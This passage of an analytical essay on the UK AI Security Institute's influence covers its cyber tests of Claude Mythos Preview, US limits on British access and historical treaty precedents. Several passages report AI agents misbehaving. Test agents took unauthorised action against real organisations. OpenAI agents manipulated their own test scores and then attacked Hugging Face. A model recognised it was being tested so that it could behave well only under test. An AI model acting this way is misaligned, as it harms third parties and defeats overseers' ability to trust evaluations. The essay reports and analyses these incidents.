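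The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete the challenges that the institute grades as expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

Each challenge tests a particular skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or weeks. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulation of a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to complete control, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged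 16.

The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed in total, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the older model. The three successes prove that the model could do it, but ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, since three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate of anything from about 7% to 65%.

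The institute's simulated network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack the industrial ones.

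CEPA says the institute warned that Mythos could break into "previously secure critical infrastructure", which is a stronger claim than the institute made in its publication.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but together with the first success on Cooling Tower it looks like real improvement.

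### Who acted on the findings

British ministers responded first. On 15 April, the technology secretary and a Cabinet Office minister warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the warning to the institute's finding that Mythos was much better at cyberattacks than any model it had previously tested. The institute itself recommended more routine measures: installing security updates, controlling who has access to what, and keeping good logs.

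ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. In May, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would track frontier AI together, including its use in cyberattacks, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. These agreements may have been in preparation before Mythos appeared, so they can't be attributed entirely to the evaluation.

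There is little sign that the evaluation changed what Anthropic did. The company had already restricted the model, and a government report confirming that Mythos was unusually capable probably did not hurt its business. GPT-5 is a better example of British influence, because OpenAI changed its product after the British tests. But a company has its own good reasons to fix a flaw that could help someone make a biological weapon, and CEPA does not mention a delay to the release. Neither case shows a developer giving up something valuable because British testers asked.

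### Inspect and the international network

The AI Security Institute has probably had its widest influence through Inspect, a free, open-source toolkit for testing AI models. A tester supplies the tasks, a method for running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test. In June 2026 the institute also published parts of the other software it uses for evaluations.

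Shared software such as Inspect makes test results easier to compare. If testers in Canberra and London ask a model the same questions but give it different amounts of time or different tools, they can get very different scores and disagree about which is right. With the same toolkit, they can at least repeat each other's tests. The US government can't withdraw Inspect, because anyone can keep a copy.

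Britain also has a central role in the international network of AI safety institutes, which it founded in 2024 with the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Kendall said in April 2026 that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met that July. Burnham has since offered the expertise of Britain's institute to other countries and asked the institute to draft standards for discussion in the G20.

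CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have more recently founded their own institutes. This is good for safety, but it makes British expertise less scarce. Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set standards for the whole world.

### How Britain lost access in September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the UK AI Security Institute. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until the American government had tested them.

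Politico broke the story on 24 September, two days after Burnham told the United Nations about his new AI defence partnership with the United States. A British official confirmed the story the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that both companies had released further models on 22 September, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

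A senior American official told Politico that the reason was "because they're American companies". The administration also said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, which is reasonable because the models are good at hacking. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the British were still able to test Mythos Preview in April.

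The US government's request did not need legal force. Anthropic appears to have followed it despite having an agreement with a British institute, and Britain had no law to counter it. Earlier in the year, the US government had gone further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites.

CEPA's article quotes Bradley calling the partnership with the American government "very robust", but doesn't mention the dispute. British Progress was more accurate in warning that Washington could cut off access at short notice.

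But the interruption was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that the AI minister, Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal. By late November the institute had results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

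Both sides can cite this episode. Britain used diplomacy to regain access within weeks from an administration that dislikes international rules, even while ministers were preparing to say publicly that AI companies could not regulate themselves. But Narayan had to persuade the American government, even though the agreements were with companies, and the same administration could change its mind again.

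If access ended, Britain's testers could still examine models after release, as any customer can, and could download open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. The AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

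Britain could study those models to learn roughly what the frontier had looked like six months earlier. That would help with planning, but it would be of little help with a model about to go on sale. It would reveal even less about the flaws of a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered to the public.

### An accident during the institute's own tests

The September dispute came at a bad time for the AI Security Institute, which was recovering from an accident. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had been working on a cyber challenge with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

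The institute contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most work resumed around 1 October, after staff tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how they designed them. So even with access to Mythos 5.1, the institute could not have run its full set of cyber tests on the model for most of September.

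The accident is embarrassing for a body that advises others on controlling AI. Someone in Washington could cite it as a reason to keep unreleased models in the US, though there are no reports that anyone has. But the institute found the problem itself and told the public quickly, which is what Burnham now wants developers to do.

### What the American testing centre may know

The American counterpart has changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It belongs to the Commerce Department. CEPA reports that the United States has also run a classified testing process since June 2026.

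Under a White House framework from August, developers can choose to submit models up to 30 days before release (Masnick, 2026, *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad*). The Americans may therefore see models before the British do, and they can use classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that they might not share even with a close ally. Their September request was meant to guarantee that they would be first. If they consistently learn more, and sooner, British results will matter much less to Washington.

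But other governments will have trouble relying on the American results. The White House does not plan to publish the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials at CAISSI, which is supposed to be an independent division of its department, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

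The strongest argument for British expertise is that Britain can be useful to most of the world without knowing as much as the US government, provided it knows more than everyone else and publishes what it knows. A Brazilian or Japanese minister who wants to know whether a model is dangerous will learn more from a public British report than from a classified American one.

The British institute is not fully independent either. It is part of a ministry, and Leung served as the prime minister's AI adviser while she was the institute's chief technology officer. On 7 September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) also complained to the director that the institute had left its request for a meeting in July unconfirmed for almost two months.

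### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about the growing risks from AI. He asked them to publish it the next day. The letter is evidence that the institute has influence within the UK, since Burnham drew on its advice when he warned about self-improving AI that week.

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post with strong opinions of its own, summarises the letter's contents. The directors reported that Anthropic's AI models now lead 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on one of its internal platforms. Automated monitors there had flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work, and people had read about 50 of them.

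The institute also found that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This is a problem because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. It matters less for tests of capability, such as whether a model can break into a network, because a model that succeeds has shown that it can. A failure is harder to trust, because the model may not have tried.

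The letter also says companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them. A test shortly before release can protect customers, but it comes too late to reveal what the model has been doing inside the company, including helping to build its successor.

That makes the companies' location more important. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, warns that faster AI research could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and to develop safeguards. To keep up, testers would need to examine models during development, as some participants had suggested at Bletchley Park. Developers are more likely to resist this than tests of finished products. Only the government with authority over them could require it, so British testers could get access several months late, however skilled they are.

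### Influence over the companies or a service to them

The institute is a very good deal for developers. British taxpayers pay experts, some with access to secret intelligence, to find dangerous flaws in a commercial product before it goes on sale. A developer that takes part can fix the flaws and tell customers that a government has tested its model. Developers can also decline to take part.

CEPA's praise for this arrangement calls for some caution because Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote the article, was a US Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, and Google owns one of the companies that the institute tests. CEPA says that opinions in its journal belong to their authors and that it protects its intellectual independence. Nothing suggests that Google influenced the article, but a large developer would welcome its favourable view of voluntary testing.

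The article also quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, as saying that the British institute has done "world-leading work". This support is welcome because it comes from a group with less at stake, but it only addresses the quality of the work, which companies are free to ignore.

People have also moved between government and industry, which could make officials more lenient with the companies. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* sets out official advice on the former prime minister's role at Anthropic, one of the developers his institute tests. A letter published by the UK Parliament raised concerns about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, and about whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. No evidence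 links either appointment to a softer test result.

Technical expertise can give the UK influence if developers need its evaluations. If buyers, insurers or foreign governments came to expect a British evaluation, a developer that refused one would have to explain why, and one that received a bad result would have a reason to delay release. The companies seem to understand how much publication matters. BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. Some of that concern is legitimate, but if a company could veto embarrassing findings, the public would be paying for its private advice.

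The institute's publication record is encouraging because it suggests that the institute does not exist only to please developers. The November letter includes details that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have chosen to publicise. It describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together for five days in July to manipulate their own test scores, and how about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

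So far the institute has had the most influence over developers when it has found problems they would want to fix anyway. Nobody has yet seen what happens when British testers tell an American company that it should not release a profitable model and the company disagrees.

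## Earlier agreements led by countries that did not dominate the field

The reply to the constraint argument holds only if a state can lead on the rules for a field it does not dominate. Britain's record on AI covers barely three years, which is too short to show whether it can. Countries have negotiated over bombs, chemicals, mines and banks for much longer, and a smaller country led some of those talks.

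### The nuclear test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris, and one of the crew later died. Alarm about fallout grew, and in 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, began talks in Geneva on banning all tests.

Britain had by far the fewest warheads of the three countries negotiating a test ban. In 1965, the nearest year with figures in *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, it had 271, the Soviet Union 6,144 and the United States 31,139. But the American government was divided over a ban, while Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted one throughout. *The Partial Test Ban* (Waldegrave, Vayrynen and Pan, 1989) credits him with helping to persuade President Eisenhower to extend a pause in testing in 1959. That year he also proposed a compromise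 on inspections to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. But he could not stop President Kennedy from resuming tests in the atmosphere in 1962.

Inspections were the main obstacle. Seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev thought they would be spies. He later admitted that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

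On 16 March 1963 Macmillan sent Kennedy a 13-page letter suggesting ways round the deadlock. One, according to the State Department's *267. Editorial Note*, was to send Khrushchev an envoy such as the diplomat Averell Harriman. American officials were suspicious, and Kennedy's first reply was discouraging. Macmillan answered with a draft letter to Khrushchev. He and Kennedy worked on the wording, partly by telephone, and Khrushchev agreed to receive their envoys. The talks in Moscow that July took ten days.

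The test ban negotiations were short because a text already existed. In August 1962 the United States and Britain had proposed a limited treaty covering tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which a country could detect without entering another's territory. The Soviet Union rejected it immediately, then accepted most of it 11 months later. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also brought the superpowers close to war and made both more eager to reach an agreement.

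Goodby, who worked on the 1963 test ban talks for the American agency that drafted the treaty, gives Macmillan a good deal of credit in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. He thinks that without British pressure, Kennedy might well have put off the key decisions until a second term. Kennedy died that November, so a delay could have meant no treaty at all. But Lord Hailsham, who led the British team in Moscow, mostly followed the lead of Harriman, the American negotiator. Hailsham later wrote that the talks would have failed if the two great powers had not basically wanted an agreement.

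The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, which benefited public health. France and China never joined and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Macmillan did not get the complete ban he had wanted. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests, of which 1,456 (about 70%) took place after 1963, most of them underground.

### The ozone treaty of 1987

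The Montreal Protocol, which many people regard as the most successful environmental treaty ever, is poor evidence that a country can lead without dominating the field. The United States pushed hardest for it and was home to the largest producer of CFCs, the chemicals it restricted.

The treaty limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from harmful ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company, made more of them than anyone else. ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany were also major producers.

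The United Nations Environment Programme convened the talks under a resolution that the United States and its allies had introduced in 1985. European industry opposed the resolution, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped pass it.

Benedick (2005) writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the European Community remained the main opponent of controls. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so he may be too harsh on the Europeans, but some of his details are hard to dismiss. His team found an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. He also told the US Senate that the British government stopped funding the Antarctic researchers who had discovered the ozone hole, and that American chemical manufacturers replaced the money. The discovery could have given Britain intellectual leadership, but its government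 was protecting an industry. Falkner (2005) agrees in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and ICI did much to shape governments' positions.

President Reagan's cabinet was split over limiting CFCs. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) includes his economic advisers' estimate that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths. In June 1987, Reagan overruled the cabinet members who opposed the limits.

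American companies had their own reason to accept a treaty. If the talks failed, the courts were likely to make the government restrict CFCs at home, which would hurt American producers while leaving their foreign competitors unrestricted. An industry coalition accepted the principle of international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol aimed to cut CFCs by about half. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman refused a request to stop making them. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, the company said it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Governments have since extended the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90, and every country has joined.

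Britain did lead later, once the largest producers had accepted limits. In March 1989 it held an ozone conference in London. A minister told Parliament that 20 countries there said they would join the protocol and 14 more said they would seriously consider it (Hansard, 1989). In another answer, a minister said that a British initiative led to Europe's call for an end to CFCs by 2000, which governments then endorsed in Helsinki (Hansard, 1989). Convening governments was useful at this stage because it brought more countries into an agreement that the most powerful ones had already made.

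### The landmine treaty of 1997

Canada's work on landmines supports the reply much better. More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines, and China, Russia and the United States held some of the largest stocks. Canada was a minor military power that could easily do without the mines.

At a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegations by inviting them back to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines before the end of 1997. The UN's disarmament talks worked by consensus, so one major power could block a ban there. Axworthy instead gathered governments that already supported a ban, and the rules for the final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed a two-thirds majority to decide. A large international campaign had spent years building public support, and it shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody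 Williams.

At the Oslo negotiations in 1997, the United States asked for exceptions to the proposed ban on anti-personnel mines, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa that December without the United States, Russia or China.

Members of the treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. By the early 2020s only about a dozen countries still made mines or reserved the right to. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, though wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine later pushed them up again. The United States has used hardly any anti-personnel mines since 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, well before Axworthy's invitation, so American restraint was not entirely due to Canada. But in 2024 the United States supplied some to Ukraine.

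Russia has laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. The ban had lasted more than 25 years without the major military powers, but it began to weaken where one of those powers became a direct threat to members.

### The London summit of 2009

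On 2 April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, the then prime minister Gordon Brown chaired a meeting of G20 leaders in London. The meeting is the obvious precedent for Burnham's plan to use the G20, but Britain had a much stronger position in finance then than it has in AI now. Governments wanted to regulate banks, and London rivalled New York as the world's leading financial centre.

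Brown also inherited the forum, as President George W. Bush had called the first G20 leaders' summit in Washington five months earlier. Brown set an ambitious agenda, lobbied for it in other capitals and pressed for a figure large enough to calm the markets. The leaders announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy, much of it through the International Monetary Fund, although some governments had already promised part of the money.

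Brown and President Obama also wanted a new round of government spending. Germany and France resisted, and the final text mostly added up existing plans. Late in the day the French and Chinese presidents disagreed over how to mention a list of tax havens. According to press accounts at the time, Obama found the compromise wording.

The summit's most lasting result was probably the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the financial system and coordinates national regulators. It replaced an existing forum (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Chatham House, 2026). Governments also agreed stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, and a system that automatically places the most important banks under closer supervision once they pass certain thresholds. Developing countries that had suffered from the crisis had little say in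 designing these rules.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think AI governance is deadlocked and that better summits will not end the deadlock. In their view, the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' model weights. Middle powers are anxious about losing access to the technology, while international bodies lack technical staff and the power to enforce rules. They therefore argue that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore.

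A crisis can change what governments will accept by giving ministers a reason to act quickly, concentrating authority in a few hands, and making the public less patient with objections. Wilkinson and colleagues examine three crises and conclude that new rules are most likely when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to do the work. The 2008 crisis met all these conditions.

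Covid-19 killed millions of people in countries of every kind, but governments argued about its origin, experts became politically controversial, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate a response. The later Pandemic Agreement leaves some of its most important commitments non-binding. Wilkinson and colleagues also discuss WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but the attack led to few international rules.

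The test ban fits the theory well, because the superpowers had been arguing for years, a frightening crisis changed their leaders' priorities, and diplomats had a draft ready. The Montreal Protocol does not fit. Benedick stresses that governments were acting to prevent future harm. They knew about the ozone hole in 1985, but most scientists considered it an anomaly during the negotiations, and no one had shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone over populated regions. Proof of damage helped to strengthen the treaty only afterwards. The landmine ban does not fit either, because landmines had been killing people for decades and no sudden disaster preceded Axworthy's invitation.

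So a crisis seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good rules. The paper has three case studies and is not, by its own account, a comprehensive review, so it can't show how often crises lead to good rules. Events since March have also tested the argument in a small way. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the White House accord followed in September. Even if such incidents contributed to the accord, it consists of voluntary promises in one country.

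The most useful part of the argument is the advice to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements that governments can adopt quickly when the politics change, and giving AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency. Goodby draws the same lesson from the test ban text. A country without the leading companies can do this work, and Britain already has a testing institute and runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. Relying on a crisis would still be a terrible plan, because a bad enough accident with advanced AI might leave nobody able to negotiate.

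### Where the comparisons with AI break down

The 1963 test ban was easier to verify than an AI agreement would be, because an explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive particles that other countries can collect, whereas training a model inside a data centre produces nothing comparable. Outsiders might notice the building and its electricity use, but they could not easily tell what the chips were doing. AI negotiators may be tempted by a similar compromise, in which governments regulate only the public release of models because they can see it. The test ban is a warning against this, since such rules would give companies a reason to keep their most capable models in internal use for longer.

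Another difference is that Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled the bombs they were negotiating about, while private companies own frontier AI models. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. An American president who signed an AI treaty would still have to make the companies that own the models comply.

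Private ownership does not necessarily prevent an agreement, since private companies made CFCs and ran most banks. But CFC makers could develop and sell substitutes, while frontier AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell if the dangerous feature of a model is its general ability. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made staying out expensive. Governments see advanced AI, unlike CFCs, as a source of military and economic power. Many banks needed public money in 2008 and 2009, and regulators could withdraw banks' licences. AI companies attracting vast private investment are in a much stronger bargaining position than those banks were.

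The landmine treaty could do good without the United States, Russia or China. Mines mostly injure people near where soldiers lay them, so each country that gave them up made some fields safer. A dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country that built it, so a country would gain much less by renouncing such models. The treaty is the best example of leadership by a country without structural power, but this difference seriously limits how well it applies to AI.

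The older methods are also slow compared with AI development. The test ban took nearly five years to negotiate, and the three governments carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962 alone. Negotiators finished the ozone treaty in nine months, but they could rely on the chemistry of CFCs staying the same. The British institute had to revise its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within weeks. An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's expert panels, which regularly reassess the evidence so that governments can tighten the limits. Those panels work over years, however, and AI testers would probably have to report every few months.

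### When convening has been enough

| Agreement | Government that pushed hardest | Its own position in the field | Did the largest producers join? | What it failed to get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Britain, working with the United States | Under 1% of warheads | Yes | A ban on underground tests |
| Ozone, 1987 | United States | Home of the largest producer | Yes | A near-total phase-out at the start |
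| Landmines, 1997 | Canada | Minor | No | American, Russian and Chinese membership |
| London G20, 2009 | Britain | Leading financial centre | Yes | A new round of government spending |

Smaller countries have led on some of these problems. Canada produced a treaty that the most powerful military states did not want, and Macmillan probably hastened one that both superpowers could accept. Neither forced a dominant power to give up something it was determined to keep. Canada went ahead without the states that objected, and Macmillan settled for a treaty that let the superpowers keep testing underground.

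Convening therefore seems to be enough when the dominant powers already have reasons to agree but distrust each other, are distracted or need a draft text. It also seems to be enough when an agreement can achieve its purpose without them. Frontier AI does not fit the second case well, for the same reasons that landmines are a poor comparison, so Britain's chances depend heavily on whether Washington and Beijing come to want limits for themselves, as Washington did over CFCs.

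Macmillan's position is probably the closest to Britain's today. He had a small share of the technology, skilled officials and unusually good access to President Kennedy. The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, was a friend of Kennedy's, and his staff discussed drafts with the Americans as they wrote them. But Britain was one of only three countries in the original negotiations because it had its own nuclear weapons. A British prime minister who wanted to join American and Chinese talks on AI would have no comparable claim to take part.

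These four cases prove very little. All of them ended in agreement, so they can't show how often similar efforts fail. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate of about 40%. They are not a random sample, because people remember and write about the treaties that succeeded. Two of the four also had a dominant or leading country in charge. Much of the evidence about who deserves credit comes from people who took part. Waldegrave, who was a British minister when he assessed Macmillan's role, warned against overemphasising the British contribution, "particularly when those who play it up were the participants".

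## Leading a group of middle powers without the United States or China

A British prime minister who wanted a place in American and Chinese talks on AI could try to win the support of a dozen other countries first. The group might also achieve something without either power, as the members of the landmine treaty did. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them.

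The leader of a group of middle powers must sometimes annoy the United States or China on the members' behalf, whereas an honest broker has to be acceptable to both.

### Which countries count as middle powers

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the sixteenth-century Italian scholar Giovanni Botero used the term "middle power" for states between the great and the small that were strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries at the UN.

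Scholars disagree about what makes a country a middle power. Some look at its army and economy, others at its influence in its region, its conduct in international bodies, or whether its diplomats call it a middle power. Britain has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so by military strength it fits poorly in the same category as Canada.

Writers on AI define middle powers more narrowly, but they don't agree on a definition either. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* uses the term for advanced economies that have kept their options open on AI strategy, such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states". A swing state is valuable to both superpowers only while it might side with either, so it would be a poor recruit for a group that expects loyalty.

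*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 survey, defines middle powers as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. It argues against using wealth as the test because that would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding rules for developers. The survey includes France and Canada because their best-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, have not trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

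The survey also includes Britain, although Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. The survey presumably treats the company as part of Google. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a guest article for the London defence think tank RUSI, calls DeepMind the only leading Western frontier lab outside the United States but still describes Britain as a middle power.

Middle powers that depend on foreign AI models may not have much else in common. Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, for example, could easily want different things from the companies that make those models.

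### The plan Liz Kendall announced

In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech at RUSI on 28 April, Kendall (2026) said that a country gains leverage by becoming "an indispensable partner" in the world's technology. Britain would therefore give its own AI companies more public support and work more closely with "other so-called middle power nations". Reuters named France, Germany and Canada among these nations.

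Kendall proposed that the countries invest together in parts of the AI industry where they share an advantage, much as the 13 members of the Quantum Development Group already do for quantum technology. Kendall also suggested combining their efforts on AI security, with the AI Security Institute's testing methods as a large part of Britain's contribution.

The plan built on fairly modest agreements. Britain already had a partnership with Canada that covered AI security, and one with Japan on AI, cyber security and data. Kendall gave a cost for only one joint project, £6 million of quantum research with Germany. Sovereign AI, a new state fund for British AI companies, was to invest £500 million. Even this fund has backed a company that came out of Google's laboratory, Isomorphic Labs, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

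Kendall assured Washington that none of this would weaken a "deep, close and enduring relationship". She said Britain was still committed to the Tech Prosperity Deal and that "stronger nations make for better allies". Her assurance is believable for what she proposed, because joint research and shared test methods would not oblige any American company to do anything. It would be much harder to keep if the group started setting conditions for American models.

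The American relationship soon looked less dependable. According to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, until the government lifted the order. In July, Chatham House wrote that relying only on closeness to the United States looked less sensible by the day.

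### Testing together

Britain has most to offer on testing. The RUSI article proposes a British-Canadian partnership with common standards and joint evaluations, which allies in Europe and Asia could join later. Canada would draw on the AI Security Institute's experience rather than start from scratch. The two countries already have a small joint research programme on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), whose partners include Anthropic.

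Sharing the work would help because few governments have enough specialists to test for every danger. One country could concentrate on hacking and another on biological weapons. The most useful test for weapons measures "human uplift", how much a model adds to what a person could already do. This test appears in only two of the laws, guidance documents and strategies covered by the survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, namely the EU's code of practice and the British institute's account of its methods.

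However, joint testing would not solve the problem of access. A developer might hesitate to turn away ten governments that are also its customers, but the June order shut out all foreigners at once.

### Buying together

Governments are large customers, and a group of them could ask for better terms than one alone. Brookings recommends binding agreements under which members buy from one another's companies, especially for hospitals, power grids and other services where control matters more than price. Members could also buy advanced chips jointly and keep a reserve, so that their work would not stop immediately if the United States cut them off.

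Governments can also put safety conditions in purchase contracts. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, but if ten governments used the same checklist, developers would have a stronger reason to meet it.

Britain could contribute the buying power of its big public sector, though it would have to open some of its budget to foreign bidders. Kendall's speech instead promised £400 million of defence spending specifically for British innovation. Canadian or Japanese ministers would want a share of such money before they reserved any of theirs for British companies.

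### Common conditions for selling models

Members could agree that no company may sell a frontier model in any of their countries without meeting the same safety requirements. This would extend the pressure the EU already applies.

In the earlier invented example, a developer makes £1 billion a year in Britain and £6 billion in the EU. Suppose it also makes £3 billion in Japan, South Korea and Canada combined, roughly in line with their populations. If all of them demand a safeguard that costs £8 billion a year, the developer complies, because leaving those markets would cost it £10 billion. If Japan, South Korea and Canada back down under threat of American tariffs, only £7 billion is at stake and the developer leaves. If Britain alone backs down, £9 billion is still at stake and it stays. Commercially, the group would need the EU far more than it needed Britain.

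It is also unclear how often conditions of sale would change the model itself. The survey reports two opposing views. One is that companies can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for Europe. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model, so making separate versions would cost more than following the code worldwide. Each seems right for some rules. A developer can file an incident report in one country only, but if it has to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, it may well do so for every customer.

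British negotiators could help write the tests, but they would be asking others to enforce requirements that Parliament had not passed.

### Using the chip supply chain

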